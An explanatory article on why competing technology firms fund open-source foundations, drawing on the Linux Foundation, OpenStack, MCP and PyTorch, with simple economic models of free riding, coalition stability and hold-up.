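# Open-source foundations as lasting collaborations among competing technology firms

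## What an open-source foundation is

An open-source foundation is a nonprofit body that holds, funds or governs openly licensed projects for several companies or communities. Well-known examples are the Apache Software Foundation, which formed around a web server; the Eclipse Foundation, whose main product is a platform for programming tools; and the Linux Foundation, which hosts the Linux operating system and now many other projects. Many of the firms behind these bodies compete with one another. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, published that December, lists board directors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Huawei.

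Linux and the Apache web server began as volunteer projects with no commercial backing. As Dirk Riehle recounts in *The Economic Case for Open Source Foundations* (2010), their importance to industry became clear during the 1990s, and developers and firms then set up nonprofit organisations so that the software's survival would depend less on the people who had started it.

### Open licences and open weights

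"Open" refers first to the software's licence. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) sets ten conditions that a licence must meet. It must let anyone redistribute the software without paying a royalty, obtain the source code in the form a programmer would work on, modify it and pass on the result. The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of use, so a company cannot publish code as open source and bar its competitors from using it.

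Licences that meet these conditions differ in whether a firm that builds the code into a product and distributes it must also open the product's own code. Reciprocal licences, such as the GPL that covers Linux, require this, while permissive licences, such as the Apache License, do not. According to Riehle, most foundations choose a permissive licence because it suits the widest range of uses among their members.

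AI models don't fit this scheme well. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) others can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are examples. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can release a model's code, documentation, data and weights on different terms. According to the article, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025. (A "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model, and the term is unrelated to open-source foundations.)

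Foundations have so far mostly hosted the tools around such models. In the annual report, Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, describes AI infrastructure as a stack of four components: PyTorch, a framework for building models; the models themselves; Ray, which spreads computation over many machines; and Kubernetes, which runs software across data centres. The Linux Foundation hosts all of them except the models.

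### What a foundation does, and who writes the code

The duties of a foundation that Riehle lists are mostly administrative. The foundation organises the community, markets the software, sorts out intellectual property, sets strategic direction, answers to its members and runs the back office. In practice, it owns the project's name as a trademark, keeps its accounts, employs staff and puts on events (the Linux Foundation held 229 in 2025). It also sets rules that let competitors work together without breaking the law. LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's branch for power-grid software, lists antitrust training, contribution agreements, licence scans and independent security audits among the services it gets from its parent.

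Most of the code in a foundation's projects comes from developers it does not employ. The Linux Foundation had 298 employees at the end of 2023, according to the data service Intellispect, while 100,182 developers contributed to its projects in 2025. The foundation expected to spend $8.4 million that year, about 3 per cent of its budget, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Paid developers write most of the changes to the Linux kernel. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, used the kernel's records to count at least 195 employers whose staff contributed to version 6.15, released in 2025. Intel's staff wrote 12.0 per cent of the changes, Google's 6.7, Red Hat's 6.1 and AMD's 6.0, and all four companies are Linux Foundation members. People with no employer wrote 6.4 per cent, and another 8.9 per cent came from developers whose affiliation LWN could not determine.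 Even if all of those developers were unpaid, volunteers wrote less than a sixth of the changes. For version 6.19, in early 2026, LWN counted 227 employers, and Intel again ranked first, at 11.1 per cent.

The kernel is an unusually commercial project, so it may overstate the companies' share, but a broader survey supports the same conclusion. According to the Linux Foundation's *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, 86 per cent of what organisations invest in open source is the working time of employees and contractors, and the rest is money. The survey estimates the total at about $7.7 billion a year, extrapolating from the $1.7 billion that its respondents reported. It covers open source in general, including projects that belong to no foundation. For *Tapestries of Innovation* (2020), Germonprez, Levy and colleagues spent four years as participant observers in the Linux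 Foundation and its projects. They describe the "volunteers" they met there as proxies for corporations.

### Joint ventures, standards, patent pools and single vendors

Companies cooperated on technology long before open source, and a foundation borrows from several older arrangements. Riehle and Berschneider (2012), in *A Model of Open Source Developer Foundations*, consider the research and development consortium the most similar. Partners in a research joint venture pool money and people and keep the results, but a foundation cannot reserve its software for members, because the open licence also covers non-members. Riehle and Berschneider infer that firms typically do not see such software as setting their own products apart. A firm that joins must therefore expect some other benefit, the most familiar being a share in lower development costs.

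A standards body produces specifications, which describe how products must behave to work together, and each company then writes its own implementation. A foundation typically produces the working code itself, but some foundations now produce specifications too. Standards and specifications make up 17 per cent of the Linux Foundation's projects, and software makes up 72 per cent. The GraphQL Foundation (2022), which supports a language for requesting data over the web, uses one pool of money to fund both a software project and a legally separate specification project. It seems more useful to classify each project by whether it produces code or a specification than to classify whole organisations.

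In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as a bundle, usually for a royalty that they divide among themselves. Foundations, by contrast, typically have contributors sign an agreement that grants all users a perpetual, royalty-free right to the patents involved. Without this grant, a user with the right to copy the code might still owe money to the owner of a patented method that the code implements. Riehle and Berschneider distinguish a grant that covers only use of the software under its original licence from one that also covers embedding it in a commercial product. Under the narrower grant, a company that sells the code inside its own product on other terms may still have to pay.

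The single-vendor open-source project is the hardest kind of project to distinguish from a foundation, because its licence can be identical. One company owns and manages the software, as with the database MySQL, and expects to earn revenue from it directly. Riehle and Berschneider picked six foundations for the first round of their study, interviewed representatives and read by-laws. Only later did they recognise that one of the six, the "Albatross" community, was the property of a single vendor, and they dropped it from the study. A user who looks only at the licence is much less likely to notice the difference.

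Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The project reported on the Model Context Protocol blog (2025) that, by December 2025, developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month and the competing products ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it. MCP's open licence gave those competitors access rights, meaning the right to use, copy and modify the technology now. It did not give them control rights, the power to decide how the technology will develop later. MCP had adopted formal governance rules earlier in 2025, but Anthropic still owned it and could decide whether to give it away. By Riehle and Berschneider's criterion of ownership, it was therefore a single-vendor project.

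That month Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block inside the Linux Foundation. Little changed from day to day, and the same maintainers stayed in charge. Under the Model Context Protocol project's current rules, seats belong to individuals and no company has a reserved place, but two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers below them. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, according to a statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack, and any change to the project's governance now needs the approval of a Linux Foundation company. The donation therefore took the project's name and final approval of its rules away from Anthropic, but did not by itself spread technical authority among rivals.

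### Charities and trade associations

Foundations vary a good deal. Riehle and Berschneider tried to describe this variation systematically by studying nine foundations created by software developers rather than software customers. Their model has six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Range among the foundations studied in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| General | Purpose, legal form, kinds of member | The Free Software Foundation admits only individuals; the Linux Foundation admits individuals and companies; Mozilla has no members |
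| Philosophy | Whether closed products may build on the code; whether development happens in public | Apache allows closed products; GENIVI, a consortium for in-car software, develops in private |
| Intellectual property | Licence, patent grant, ownership of copyright | The Free Software Foundation requires contributors to sign over copyright; KDE, a desktop project, leaves it optional |
| Governance | How people and companies gain seats and rank | Apache and the Linux Foundation elect board members; Mozilla's board answers only to itself |
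| Financing | Dues, sponsorship, gifts, commercial subsidiaries | Mozilla lives mainly on its subsidiary's income from web search |
| Operations | Who supplies servers and office work | Apache supplies its own infrastructure; GENIVI leaves it to members |

The model is more useful as a set of terms for describing foundations than as a theory of them. Riehle and Berschneider built it from these nine cases and then applied it to the same nine, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the model still needed proper validation.

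The choice with the most legal weight, shown in the first row, is whether the foundation exists to benefit the public or its members. Under the US tax code, a foundation that benefits the public can be a 501(c)(3) organisation, which is a charity, and donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. One that benefits its members can be a 501(c)(6) organisation, a trade association in the same class as a chamber of commerce, but donors cannot deduct gifts to it.

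Apache is a 501(c)(3) whose members are individuals. A person can rise from user to contributor, then to committer (someone who can change the code without prior review), then to a project's management committee and perhaps to the board, a path that has become the model for such foundations. A company can sponsor Apache or pay staff to work on its projects, but it cannot become a member. The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6), which companies can join as members by paying dues.

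A foundation that exists to benefit its members can also benefit the public, as Riehle and Berschneider point out, but public benefit is not its primary purpose. The licence works the same way under either legal form, so someone who downloads Linux has no fewer rights for getting it from a trade association. The legal form affects whose interests the directors must put first when those of the members and the public diverge.

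### How the Linux Foundation is built

The Linux Foundation, formed by the merger of two older Linux organisations, is an umbrella body for directed funds and technical projects. A directed fund is a pool of money that a board of paying members spends on a named purpose. The technical projects write the code.

The Confidential Computing Consortium is a directed fund for technology that protects data while a processor is working on it. Under the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, whose charter was last amended in May 2025, the fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" in support of technical projects. A company must belong to the Linux Foundation before it can join the fund. The fund's governing board approves a yearly budget and may never commit more than it has raised. But the Linux Foundation holds the money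 and has final authority over its use. It also charges an administrative fee of 9 per cent of the first $1 million the fund receives each year and 6 per cent of anything above that, so a fund that raised $3 million in a year would pay $210,000. The board can amend the charter by a two-thirds vote, subject to the Linux Foundation's approval. It may not turn away applicants because they compete with existing members.

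The technical projects have their own charters. Legally, each is often a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, a type of Delaware company that can be divided into many separate units. The Linux Foundation's *The FinOps Foundation Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* describes its project on managing cloud spending as a series, and MCP has the same form. Trademarks go to LF Projects or the Linux Foundation, but copyright does not have to. In 2010 Riehle called it common practice for a foundation to own the copyright in all its code, whereas MCP's contributors keep theirs and license their work to everyone, so the code base has no single owner.

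Funding and engineering decisions are not completely separate. The consortium's board and technical council decide which projects to admit, and a body that admits projects and pays for their upkeep has some influence over them regardless of their charters. In their field study, Germonprez and colleagues found that the Linux Foundation, as the umbrella body, did little to steer individual projects and concentrated on shared needs such as security, licensing and training. They looked closely at only two projects, one for financial messaging and one for recording software licences, so the finding is only suggestive for a portfolio that now includes nearly 1,500 project communities.

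That count comes from the 2025 annual report, as does a figure of 2,126 members. The report also mentions "more than 1,400 companies" as members; the larger number presumably includes nonprofits and public bodies. Developers from 21,624 organisations contributed code, about ten times the number of organisations that paid dues. The foundation forecast revenue of $311.3 million for 2025, including $133.3 million from memberships and donations. It forecast spending of $284.8 million, nearly two thirds of it on project support.

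The latest tax filing, in ProPublica's compilation *The Linux Foundation*, gives lower figures, with revenue of $220.7 million and expenses of $204.4 million for 2024. A year's growth explains part of the gap, but a rise of 41 per cent would be well above any year since 2019, and the two documents may count gross receipts differently. The filed figures are safer for judging the trend. They show revenue of $23.1 million in 2013, a small loss in 2018, a fall in revenue in 2020, and growth in every year after that.

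## Why firms pay for software their rivals can use for free

The Linux Foundation has grown even though most of what its members pay for is also available to firms that pay nothing. Riehle argues that a company can gain from supporting a foundation by sharing the cost of software it needs, selling more of the products that customers use with that software, and reaching a larger market.

### Shared costs, complementary products and larger markets

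Cost sharing is the oldest of these motives. In the late 1990s, several incompatible graphical interfaces competed on Unix and Linux desktops. Unix had already lost the desktop to Microsoft Windows, so a graphical interface was purely a cost to Linux distributors, and any good-enough one would do. Red Hat, SUSE, IBM and HP supported common desktops instead of competing over them. Their support helped consolidate GNOME and KDE, each of which has its own foundation. Customers can save money in the same way. In 2010 Riehle saw the US healthcare industry moving towards requiring its software contractors to use and extend shared open-source code.

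The argument about complementary products applies to products that customers buy together, such as a business application and the operating system it runs on. Suppose a customer will pay 100 for the pair and the operating system's licence costs 30. The application's vendor can then charge at most 70, or up to 100 if the operating system is free. With a free operating system, the vendor can also lower its price and sell to customers who couldn't afford the pair before. If the application costs 40 to supply, the vendor makes a profit when the pair sells for more than 70 with the paid operating system, or more than 40 with the free one.

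Riehle therefore treats a vendor's spending on open source as a subsidy, paid out of the extra profit on its own product. His example is IBM, whose operating system OS/2 was losing to Windows. By backing Linux, IBM gained an alternative that kept Microsoft's licence fees in check. Chip makers have a similar motive. Intel, the largest corporate contributor to recent versions of the Linux kernel, is a complementor, a firm whose product gains value by working with the shared technology.

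According to the market-size argument, firms pay for a shared platform because it can bring them more customers. A firm can sell an application only to customers who run the platform it is built on. If many vendors build for one open platform, the wider choice of applications attracts more customers to it, and each vendor can sell to more people. Rivals on the same platform therefore have a common interest in helping it beat other platforms.

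OpenStack, a collection of open-source programs for running cloud data centres, is a good example. Rackspace, a web-hosting company, started it with NASA in 2010, and HP later sold competing cloud services built on it. Both companies also competed with Amazon, the market leader. *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (Teixeira, Mian and Hytti, 2016) quotes a Gartner analyst who wrote in 2012 that OpenStack's service providers feared businesses would buy computing infrastructure primarily from Amazon. A strong OpenStack was worth having for HP and Rackspace, even though they had to share it with each other.

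These arguments explain why a firm would want the software to exist, but they don't fully explain why it would pay for it. IBM would have had its alternative to Windows even if other companies had done all the work on Linux. Riehle mentions benefits that go mainly to participants, such as visibility to customers and a strong position in the project, which he considers a significant advantage over later competitors. But he doesn't estimate what these benefits are worth, and he acknowledges that the field lacked economic models for deciding how much a firm should invest.

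### A worked example of free riding

Free riding means using a shared result without helping to pay for it. Suppose that three competing firms need the same component, which is worth 15 to each of them and costs 12 to build. If each firm builds a private copy, each nets 3. If they build one copy together, each pays 4 for the work and 1 for coordination, such as meetings and legal advice, and nets 10. Free riding can be tempting because a firm that pays nothing and uses the copy the other two build nets 15.

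If the three firms publish the component under an open licence and one stops contributing, that firm can still use the component. It nets 15, which is 5 more than before. The other two each pay 6 for the work and 1 for coordination, and net 8, which is 2 less than before.

| Firms contributing | Each contributor pays | Each contributor nets | Each free rider nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | – |
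| 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 0 | – | – | 0 |

A second firm would gain even more by leaving, since its net would rise from 8 to 15. The last firm would still build the component alone, because a net of 3 is better than nothing, so free riding doesn't prevent the component from existing in this example. The three firms even net slightly more in total (33, compared with 30 when all of them contribute), because nobody has to pay for coordination. But one firm pays the whole bill, and each firm would prefer that one of the others did. If all three wait, none of them gets the component.

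It is easier to guess which firm will pay when some value the component more than others. If it is worth 30 to one firm, 10 to another and 5 to the third, only the first would build it alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group may get a shared good because one member values it enough to pay for all of it, and that members who value it less then tend to pay a smaller share of the cost than they receive of the benefit.

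The temptation to let other firms pay can disappear if the component costs more than any one firm would pay. If it costs 30 and three equal firms each value it at 15, each would pay 11, including coordination, and net 4. If one left, the other two would have to pay 16 each for something worth 15 to them, so they would give up and the firm that left would get nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to stay. This works only if every contribution is essential, which is plausible for three firms but much less so for a body as large as the Linux Foundation.

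### When a coalition is stable

Economists usually describe this problem in terms taken from research on cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. The approach goes back to 1983, when d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, analysed a market in which a dominant cartel sets the price and outside firms take it as given. They showed that every firm gains from the cartel, but that outsiders gain disproportionately because they get the high price without restricting their own output. They also showed that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite and the firms are identical. A firm that uses a foundation's software without contributing is in much the same position as a firm outside the cartel, although a foundation doesn't fix prices.

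By this test, the coalition of three in the original example (where the component costs 12) is not internally stable, because a member can raise its net from 10 to 15 by leaving. Neither is a coalition of two. The only stable arrangement is a single contributor. That firm would lose 3 by stopping, and an outsider's net would fall from 15 to 8 if it joined.

The result changes if contributors get something that free riders don't, such as influence over the design or employees who know the code well. Suppose this private return is worth the same to each contributor. If it is worth at least 5, a member of the three-firm coalition no longer gains by leaving. But a private return of 5 or 6 would not be enough to build the coalition one firm at a time. With a return of 6, a firm that joined a lone contributor would net 14, which is less than the 15 it gets by free riding. If both outsiders joined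 at the same time, each would net 16. This may be one reason foundations often start with several prominent members, as the Agentic AI Foundation did.

A closed joint venture is easier to hold together. If only members can use the component, a firm that leaves has to build its own and nets 3, so it prefers to stay and net 10 even without a private return. An open-source foundation gives up this protection for a chance of wide adoption, which the market-size argument depends on. A component that only three firms may use is unlikely to become an industry's common platform. The foundation may also get work from firms it never invited. OpenStack accepted code from anyone, including customers such as AT&T and the physics laboratory CERN.

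Openness also offers some protection against hold-up, the risk that whoever controls a technology will exploit firms that have already invested in it. That protection depends on how the members govern the project.

### What contributors get that free riders do not

I have seen no estimate of the private return for a real project, but interviews with developers give some idea of what it consists of. Nguyen Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2017), in *Coopetition of software firms in Open source software ecosystems*, interviewed ten company-employed developers. They worked on Wireshark, which analyses network traffic; Samba, which lets different kinds of computer share files and printers; and Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites. ("Coopetition" is the management literature's word for cooperation between competitors.)

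Firms can lower their maintenance costs by contributing their changes to the public project. A firm that keeps a change to itself has to merge that change with every new public version. A Bootstrap developer explained that anyone who makes a private change to the core has to maintain a separate version of the code, called a fork, on their own. A Wireshark developer said his standing in the project let his firm get changes into the public version quickly, so it didn't need its own version. Contributors may also get more help. Another Wireshark developer said he made more effort for a colleague whose work he knew than for a stranger. A Samba developer accepted that everyone would use his firm's improvements, because "we get back as much as we give out".

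These developers worked for firms that were already contributing, and Nguyen Duc and colleagues found some of them through personal contacts. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the benefits, but weak evidence that those benefits would persuade a firm that currently uses the software without contributing. The developers also may not have set their employers' budgets. In its review of earlier research, *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists other motives that managers might care about more, including recruiting engineers, influencing standards and improving the company's reputation.

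### Sharing some code and keeping the rest

The example has so far assumed that a firm loses nothing when its rivals do well. Suppose instead that each firm loses a quarter of whatever each rival nets, because some of its customers switch. When all three share the work, each firm's 10 falls to 5. When all three build privately, each firm's 3 falls to 1.5, so sharing is still better. It remains better until the loss reaches a half, at which point anything one firm gains comes entirely from the other two.

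Rivalry makes free riding more attractive because a firm that leaves also raises its rivals' costs, so the private return needed to keep the three firms together rises from 5 to 6. Rivalry also gives a firm that builds alone a reason to keep its work secret. Without rivalry, it nets 3 whether or not it publishes the component. With a loss of a quarter, publishing leaves it 6 worse off than if every firm had built its own copy.

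How much a firm loses by sharing software with its rivals depends on the component. Few customers choose a phone for the code that manages its memory, so a phone maker loses little if its competitors have equally good code. It could lose a lot by giving them the features that customers buy the phone for. A firm in this position should share only the parts that don't differentiate its product.

The innovation researcher Joachim Henkel found that firms using embedded Linux, the versions of Linux inside devices such as routers, published some of their code and protected the rest, a practice known as selective revealing. The GPL doesn't require these firms to send their improvements back to the public project, but *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), based on a sample of 268, found that they voluntarily contributed many of their own developments and received informal development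 help from other firms.

The Wireshark developers made a similar distinction. One thought it acceptable to contribute code for reading network protocols that standards bodies had already published. Another withheld code for his firm's proprietary protocol because only the firm had a legitimate reason to look at it.

Firms may also share because they need different things. Henkel (2004), in *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, modelled two firms that compete on quality and need the same two technologies, but each depends more on a different one. Intuitively, each firm can concentrate on the technology that matters most to it and receive the other's work on the second. Henkel found that the firms could choose to reveal their work, and that the outcome was then better than under secrecy. The model is stylised and has only two firms, but it shows that sharing between direct competitors doesn't require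 altruism or a legal obligation.

Managers don't necessarily work out the business case in advance. *The emergence of openness* (Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy, 2014) found that customers first pushed makers of embedded Linux components to become more open. Some of these makers then learned that giving up certain intellectual property rights could help their business, and they began to compete on openness.

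### How rivals worked together in OpenStack

If this account is right, rivals should be willing to work on the same code unless it is too close to what they sell. Teixeira, Robles and González-Barahona (2015), in *Lessons learned from applying social network analysis*, studied this in Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages computing power. Among the ten companies that contributed most to Nova between 2010 and 2014, they linked any two developers who had changed the same file during the same release cycle. They grouped the companies by how they earned revenue and calculated each group's density, the proportion of possible links between developers that actually existed.

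| Source of revenue | Density among firms competing for it | Density among the other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary software | 0.472 | 0.362 |
| Complementary hardware | 0.459 | 0.434 |
| Distribution and support | 0.460 | 0.425 |
| Public cloud services | 0.320 | 0.458 |

In three of the four comparisons, firms that competed for the same revenue collaborated more than the others did. (All ten companies sold consulting and similar services, so those had no comparison group.) The exception was public cloud services, which HP, Rackspace and Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu Linux, all sold. This fits the theory quite well, because a company that rents out computing power on OpenStack sells something very close to what the shared software does, so a rival's gain is likely to hurt it more.

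I would not put much weight on the smaller differences, though.

The gaps for hardware and for distribution are only 0.025 and 0.035, and the groups overlap, with IBM in three of them. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only the top ten contributors, so it leaves out any company that stayed away because of its rivals. Two of the three researchers also had ties to Bitergia, a data company whose customers included the OpenStack Foundation, although the third collected and analysed all the data.

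Developers who edit the same file may also not be cooperating deliberately. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Companies Collaborate in Open Source Ecosystems?*, distinguish intentional collaboration, often between companies with a business relationship, from passive collaboration, in which companies happen to need the same project. HP and IBM both worked on Nova because both sold computing services that relied on it. Firms with the same source of revenue tend to need the same code, which could by itself explain why they work on more of the same files. That would still support the economic argument, because rivalry didn't keep them from working on common code, but it wouldn't show that rivals seek each other out.

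The software company Citrix is an example of how little a firm may give up by leaving an open-source collaboration. Citrix joined OpenStack at the start, partly to make sure it worked with Citrix's own product, XenServer. In 2012 the company switched its main effort to CloudStack, a competing open-source system that worked better with Amazon's services. Yet in both projects' records from November 2012 to April 2015, Teixeira, Mian and Hytti found ten developers who had contributed to both, six of them from Citrix. The company became a corporate sponsor of the OpenStack Foundation in April 2015. A partner that left a closed joint venture would probably have found it harder to keep working on the product and then return.

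### Who did the work

A small share of companies did most of the work on OpenStack. In *Companies’ Participation in OSS Development*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) analysed its commits (recorded changes to the code) from July 2010 to January 2017. They removed 92,829 commits by automated accounts and identified each developer's employer at the time of each of the remaining 362,996. They asked a sample of developers to check the results, and 42 of the 45 who replied confirmed their recorded employers. Companies made about 90 per cent of the commits, and about 10 per cent of the companies made 80 per cent of the commits.

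Contributions to OpenStack seem to fit Olson's prediction that those who value a shared good most will contribute the most to it. Companies that sold complete cloud systems based on OpenStack contributed the most and worked on the widest range of projects. Companies that only used OpenStack in their own operations also worked on many projects but contributed less. However, unequal contributions don't prove free riding, because a firm that does little of the work may also get little of the benefit. Larger firms also have more engineers to spare. The data also exclude the most complete free riders, companies that use OpenStack but never contribute code.

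Commit counts also miss a lot of work, and a one-line correction can count as much as a major new feature. Zhang and colleagues chose to count commits and developers because these measures are simple and widely used, and they suggest that future research include bug fixes, email discussions and code review. Including review alone could change the results considerably. In the release cycle that ended in April 2014, 313 developers contributed code to Nova and 483 reviewed it, according to Teixeira and colleagues. Commits also leave out membership dues and time spent on governance. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a good measure of who wrote the changes, but it shows only roughly who paid for OpenStack.

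Other projects show a similar imbalance. In Wireshark and Samba, according to *Do software firms collaborate or compete?* (2018), most firms contributed little and a few did a large share of the work. Of the 228 firms with developers in Wireshark, 78 per cent had only one.

Many projects within OpenStack involved little collaboration. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, estimate that a single company did most of the work on about 70 per cent of the projects in each version. Some of these projects were of little interest to anyone else. The storage company Linbit, for instance, was the only contributor to a plug-in that helped to install its own product. In other cases, one firm paid for something that others could use, like the lone contributor in the example.

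Companies also left often. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 12 per cent of the companies active in one version had gone by the next. The number of contributing companies fell from 222 in OpenStack's 14th version to 86 in its 24th. The most common reasons for leaving were that the company had achieved its goals or had failed to, and companies that contributed more tended to stay longer. This is roughly what one would expect if firms contribute only while they get a private return.

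A departure matters most when the company that leaves was doing most of the work. Rackspace started a networking project called Quark, which became inactive after Rackspace withdrew. A dominant company may also discourage others from joining. Zhang, He and Zhou surveyed 34 OpenStack developers, and 18 believed that projects dominated by one company attract fewer other participants. One said smaller participants worry that "they are free labor to the main sponsor of the project".

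## How neutral governance divides control among rivals

When a company helps to build software dominated by a competitor, the competitor may later take the software in a direction that makes the company's work useless. Foundations try to reduce that risk through neutral governance, meaning rules that prevent any single company from deciding the future of a shared project. *Open Source Is Not One Thing* (2026), a typology of open-source software, includes such rules in its definition of a foundation-governed project.

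### Access rights and control rights

An open licence grants access rights but not control rights, such as the right to choose later features, accept or reject changes and decide which hardware the software supports. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, add that whoever holds control rights makes these decisions only once uncertainties that no contract could cover have been resolved. A contributor therefore can't protect itself with a detailed agreement at the start.

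Companies that start open-source projects tend to share information more readily than control. West and O'Mahony (2008) compared 12 such projects in *The role of participation architecture in growing sponsored open source communities*. The projects were more likely to offer transparency, which lets outsiders follow the work, than accessibility, which lets outsiders influence it.

Control can also be informal. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, directed its development because other developers accepted his authority, and his role only later gained a semi-official title, "Benevolent Dictator for Life". A foundation can't redistribute expertise by writing a new charter, as it can with formal rights.

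Neutral governance does not require equal influence. A company that employs half of a project's developers will usually have more say than one that employs a single developer. The rules can still be neutral as long as the larger company cannot overrule everyone else.

### How hold-up works

Control rights matter to contributors mainly because of the risk of hold-up. Suppose a chip maker wants its processors to work with a popular framework for building AI models that another company controls. Adapting the framework costs 10 and would add 16 in profit from chip sales, so the work is worth doing. But once the chip maker has spent the 10, it can't get the money back, and the code is of little use with any other framework.

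The framework's owner can now threaten to drop support for the chip unless it gets something in return, such as a discount. The chip maker would give up almost all of the 16 to prevent that, because it gets nothing if support is dropped. If the two companies settle on half each, the chip maker has spent 10 to get 8. A chip maker that foresees this won't spend the 10, and nobody gets the net gain of 6.

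Even when acting in good faith, the owner might redesign the framework to suit its own data centres and break the chip maker's code as a side effect. If the chip maker earns the full 16 when support lasts and nothing when it ends, the investment makes sense only when the chance of losing support is below 37.5 per cent.

This reasoning comes from property rights theory, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore set out between 1986 and 1990. The theory predicts that firms with no say in later decisions will invest too little, especially if they have poor alternatives when cooperation breaks down.

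Yue and Nagle argue that complementors such as chip makers have worse alternatives than firms that only use the framework. A company that builds an app relies on the framework's public interface, which the owner is unlikely to change much because every user's programs depend on its commands. The licence also guarantees the company continued access. A chip maker, by contrast, relies on particular connections inside the code. It could fork the framework, but its customers would probably stay with the main version.

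PyTorch, the AI framework that Meta created, requires a lot of this work. A chip maker has to write its own versions of the basic mathematical operations, manage the chip's memory and support several compilers, which translate a model into instructions for the hardware. Until version 1.8, in March 2021, Nvidia's were the only graphics processors with first-class support. InfoQ's *PyTorch Content* lists recent examples of other companies' continuing investments, including TorchTPU, which Google developed for its own chips with Meta's help, and TorchNeuron, which Amazon developed for its Trainium chips.

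### Foundations as boundary organisations

If a founding company gives up control, another body has to take it on. In *Boundary Organizations*, O'Mahony and Bechky (2008) used interviews and observation to study how four open-source communities came to work with firms that defended proprietary software. The communities and firms had divergent interests but shared some goals, which they pursued through a new organisation that stood between them. O'Mahony and Bechky call this a boundary organisation. It helped both sides manage governance, membership, ownership and control over production.

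Governance in a software foundation is largely about who votes on budgets and strategy. Membership rules determine who can join and on what terms. Ownership covers assets such as the project's name, and control over production is the power to change the code. In the Linux Foundation, for example, a company may have a vote on the budget but no right to add code to a release.

GNOME, the Linux desktop project, keeps companies further from decisions. Its members elect the board of directors every year, according to the GNOME handbook, while fee-paying partners belong to a separate advisory board. The advisory board helps the directors guide the project but has no decision-making authority.

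O'Mahony and Bechky studied communities that wanted to work with companies on acceptable terms. PyTorch, by contrast, was created by a company, and other companies needed reassurance. The same four matters arise in both cases, but the 2008 study is only indirect evidence that a foundation can reassure one company about another.

### Meta hands over PyTorch

Meta released PyTorch in 2017, and by the time of Yue and Nagle's study almost 70 per cent of machine-learning papers with published code used it. Meta's employees made 71 per cent of the project's commits up to 2024. Other companies made 18 per cent, and universities and people with no identified employer made most of the rest.

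In September 2022 Meta announced that PyTorch would move to a new PyTorch Foundation inside the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board. The software kept its permissive open-source licence, so the transfer changed control rights without changing access rights. Researchers rarely get to observe one change without the other.

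The change in control was limited. According to PyTorch (2022), the board would make business decisions, but technical decisions would stay with individual maintainers. The project put its technical rules in writing for the first time, without changing how it worked. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* that the transfer itself would not affect the code or the way developers operated.

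Yue and Nagle still consider it a substantial loss of control for Meta, which could no longer set the project's direction by itself. For example, Meta could previously have decided alone to stop supporting a certain chip, but now the new board could intervene. Yue and Nagle can only speculate about why Meta agreed, but they suggest that as the ways to profit from AI became clearer, sole control became less valuable to Meta than attracting investment from other companies.

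### Who contributed more, and who contributed less

Yue and Nagle collected the commits that 4,138 people made to PyTorch's public repositories between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified employers from email addresses and online profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. Meta employed 1,402 of the contributors and other companies employed 569, including 265 at chip makers. A second sample of 964 people at 72 companies also includes outside companies' contributors to TensorFlow, Google's competing framework.

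The analysis treats April to September 2022 as a transition, because Meta and the Linux Foundation had agreed on the transfer in principle that spring and were privately recruiting a few other members. Yue and Nagle estimated how likely a contributor was to make at least one commit in a given month. Their regression coefficients imply these rates:

| Contributors' employer | Before the transition | During it | After it |
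|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| University or no known employer | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chip makers account for the whole increase among outside companies. Their rate roughly doubled, while the rate for app developers and cloud providers did not change significantly. Yue and Nagle report increases of 25.7 per cent for outside companies and 47.1 per cent for chip makers, but they divide by the later rate. The same coefficients give increases of about 35 and 103 per cent when measured from the earlier rate, as is usual.

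Meta's participation rose during the transition and then fell sharply, to about its earlier level. A long-term decline relative to people with no known employer is statistically significant if the data start in May 2020 or later, but not if they start in April 2020, as in the main analysis. An unusually large number of Meta's established contributors also stopped working on PyTorch just before the announcement.

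Because Meta did so much of the work, its retreat offset most of the gain from other companies, so overall participation in PyTorch rose only slightly. Yue and Nagle conclude that giving up control shifts incentives from the founding company to others and doesn't necessarily increase the total.

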